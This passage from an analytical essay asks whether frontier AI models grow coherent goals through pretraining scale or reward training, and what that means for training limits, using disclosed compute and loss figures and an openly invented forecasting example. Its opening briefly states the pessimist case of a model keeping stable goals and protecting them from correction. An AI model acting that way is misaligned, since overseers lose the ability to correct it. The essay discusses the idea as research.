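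This is a strong argument that developers will eventually build systems that are coherent within a task. A contractor can follow each client's plans for a year without having a settled taste in architecture. Similarly, two copies of a model could each pursue a user's project for a month while working against each other because their instructions differ. The pessimist's case also depends on the model having goals that stay the same across tasks and that it would protect from correction.

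Ability can also increase without coherence increasing, at least in some senses of "coherence". One participant in the same discussion agreed with the survey judgment that Google is less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Another observed that people gain power by earning money, making contacts and studying, but become more coherent by reflecting on what they want, so success at one need not bring the other.

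Even if useful work guarantees that models eventually become coherent, the source of that coherence still determines when it arrives and what could delay it. A limit on pretraining would slow coherence if it comes from scale, but would have little effect if it comes from reward training. If coherence comes from a persona, the source also determines who chooses the goals.

### Where the compute went

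For several years, model size offered a clear trend to extrapolate. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, puts the growth in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies turned to reasoning training because, for a time, it offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone.

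The trend changed again in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also reports that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the older figures.

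No leading company has published how it divides compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The clearest disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model, using more compute on it than went into pretraining the base model. The article concludes that frontier laboratories do the same, but one coding model can't establish that. Lambert (2026) gives indirect support in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, where he warns that full post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for open researchers, much as pretraining did around the start of 2023.

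The answer also depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic operations or chip time. To estimate costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. A company that divided its operations equally between the two would then spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning, and could truthfully report either split.

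Even less is public about parameter counts. The evidence from open models is mixed. *Ring-Zero* trained a base model with a trillion parameters, while Google's largest Gemma grew only from 27 to 31 billion between its third and fourth generations. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an Anthropic researcher confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning.

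In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov lowered his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 to 450 billion active parameters (those used for each token). He expects a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 to produce a model larger than any Claude so far. These are an outsider's estimates, and the falling loss at OpenAI does not settle the question either, because better data and algorithms lower loss without adding parameters.

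### Loss, ability and coherence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and writes that other methods mostly harness what it produces. He proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI reaches a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

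Comparing models with known losses helps test how far pretraining alone can predict ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, although the two models had about the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

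Pachocki can still be right that post-training harnesses something that pretraining supplies. If size and post-training work together, a better base model would make each round of reinforcement learning more productive. But loss alone failed to predict ability in these cases, and there is no reason to expect it to do better for coherence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The same objection applies to any pessimist or optimist who claims to know the loss at which a model will acquire stable goals.

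Epoch AI's index, which doesn't measure coherence, shows a similar split. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reward training is the obvious explanation, though Epoch AI dates the general acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out.

### One forecast along two axes

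An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of axis can change a forecast. Suppose a researcher asks a company's best model each question in two different wordings and counts how often the answers agree. In early 2023 they agree half the time, or odds of 1 to 1. By early 2026 they agree 95% of the time, or odds of about 20 to 1. Measured by the natural logarithm of these odds, coherence has risen by about 3 units, and the researcher wants to forecast the next two years.

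Along the pretraining axis, the researcher credits the whole gain to falling loss. At OpenAI's slower rate, loss fell by 3 × 0.022 = 0.066 over those three years. At the faster rate it will fall by 2 × 0.156 = 0.312 over the next two, so the forecast gain is

3 × 0.312 / 0.066 ≈ 14.

On the reinforcement learning axis, the researcher credits the same gain to outcome rewards, which became important with the first reasoning models, about a year and a half before early 2026. That works out to 2 units a year, so if reward training keeps growing at the same pace, it will add 4 units over the next two years.

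| Next two years | Coherence follows pretraining loss | Coherence follows outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on training | +14 | +4 |
| Loss held at today's level | 0 | +4, or more if companies shift effort to rewards |
| Reward training held at today's level, loss still falling | +14 | 0 |

Both columns show the same past, but their forecasts imply opposite policies. Holding loss constant stops the growth in the first column but not in the second. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that companies might respond to such a limit by intensifying reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment risks.

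The forecast of 14 units is also suspiciously high. It would raise the odds of agreement from 20 to 1 to about 29 million to 1, while a gain of 4 would raise them to about 1,100 to 1. The first figure is so extreme because the calculation includes a large gain in coherence from years when loss hardly changed. METR, where Cotra and colleagues work, estimates the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, which gives forecasts of 8 to 20 units. If coherence did improve in the years when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, pretraining loss probably didn't drive the improvement.

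Persona concentration is not in the table because it has no rate to extrapolate. A model could gain 10 units when a developer cleans up its post-training data and lose them when the next version's data includes conflicting examples.

Researchers could test the two axes on existing models. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, and GPT-4.5 had a lower one. If coherence follows loss, GPT-4.5 should be the most coherent on a forced-choice test, with the other two about equal. If it follows outcome rewards, o3 should be the most coherent. The three Sonnet models would allow a similar comparison at nearly constant loss. OpenAI and Anthropic would need to run the tests on any models they have withdrawn. They would also need to say how the assistant training differed, since o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than reinforcement learning.
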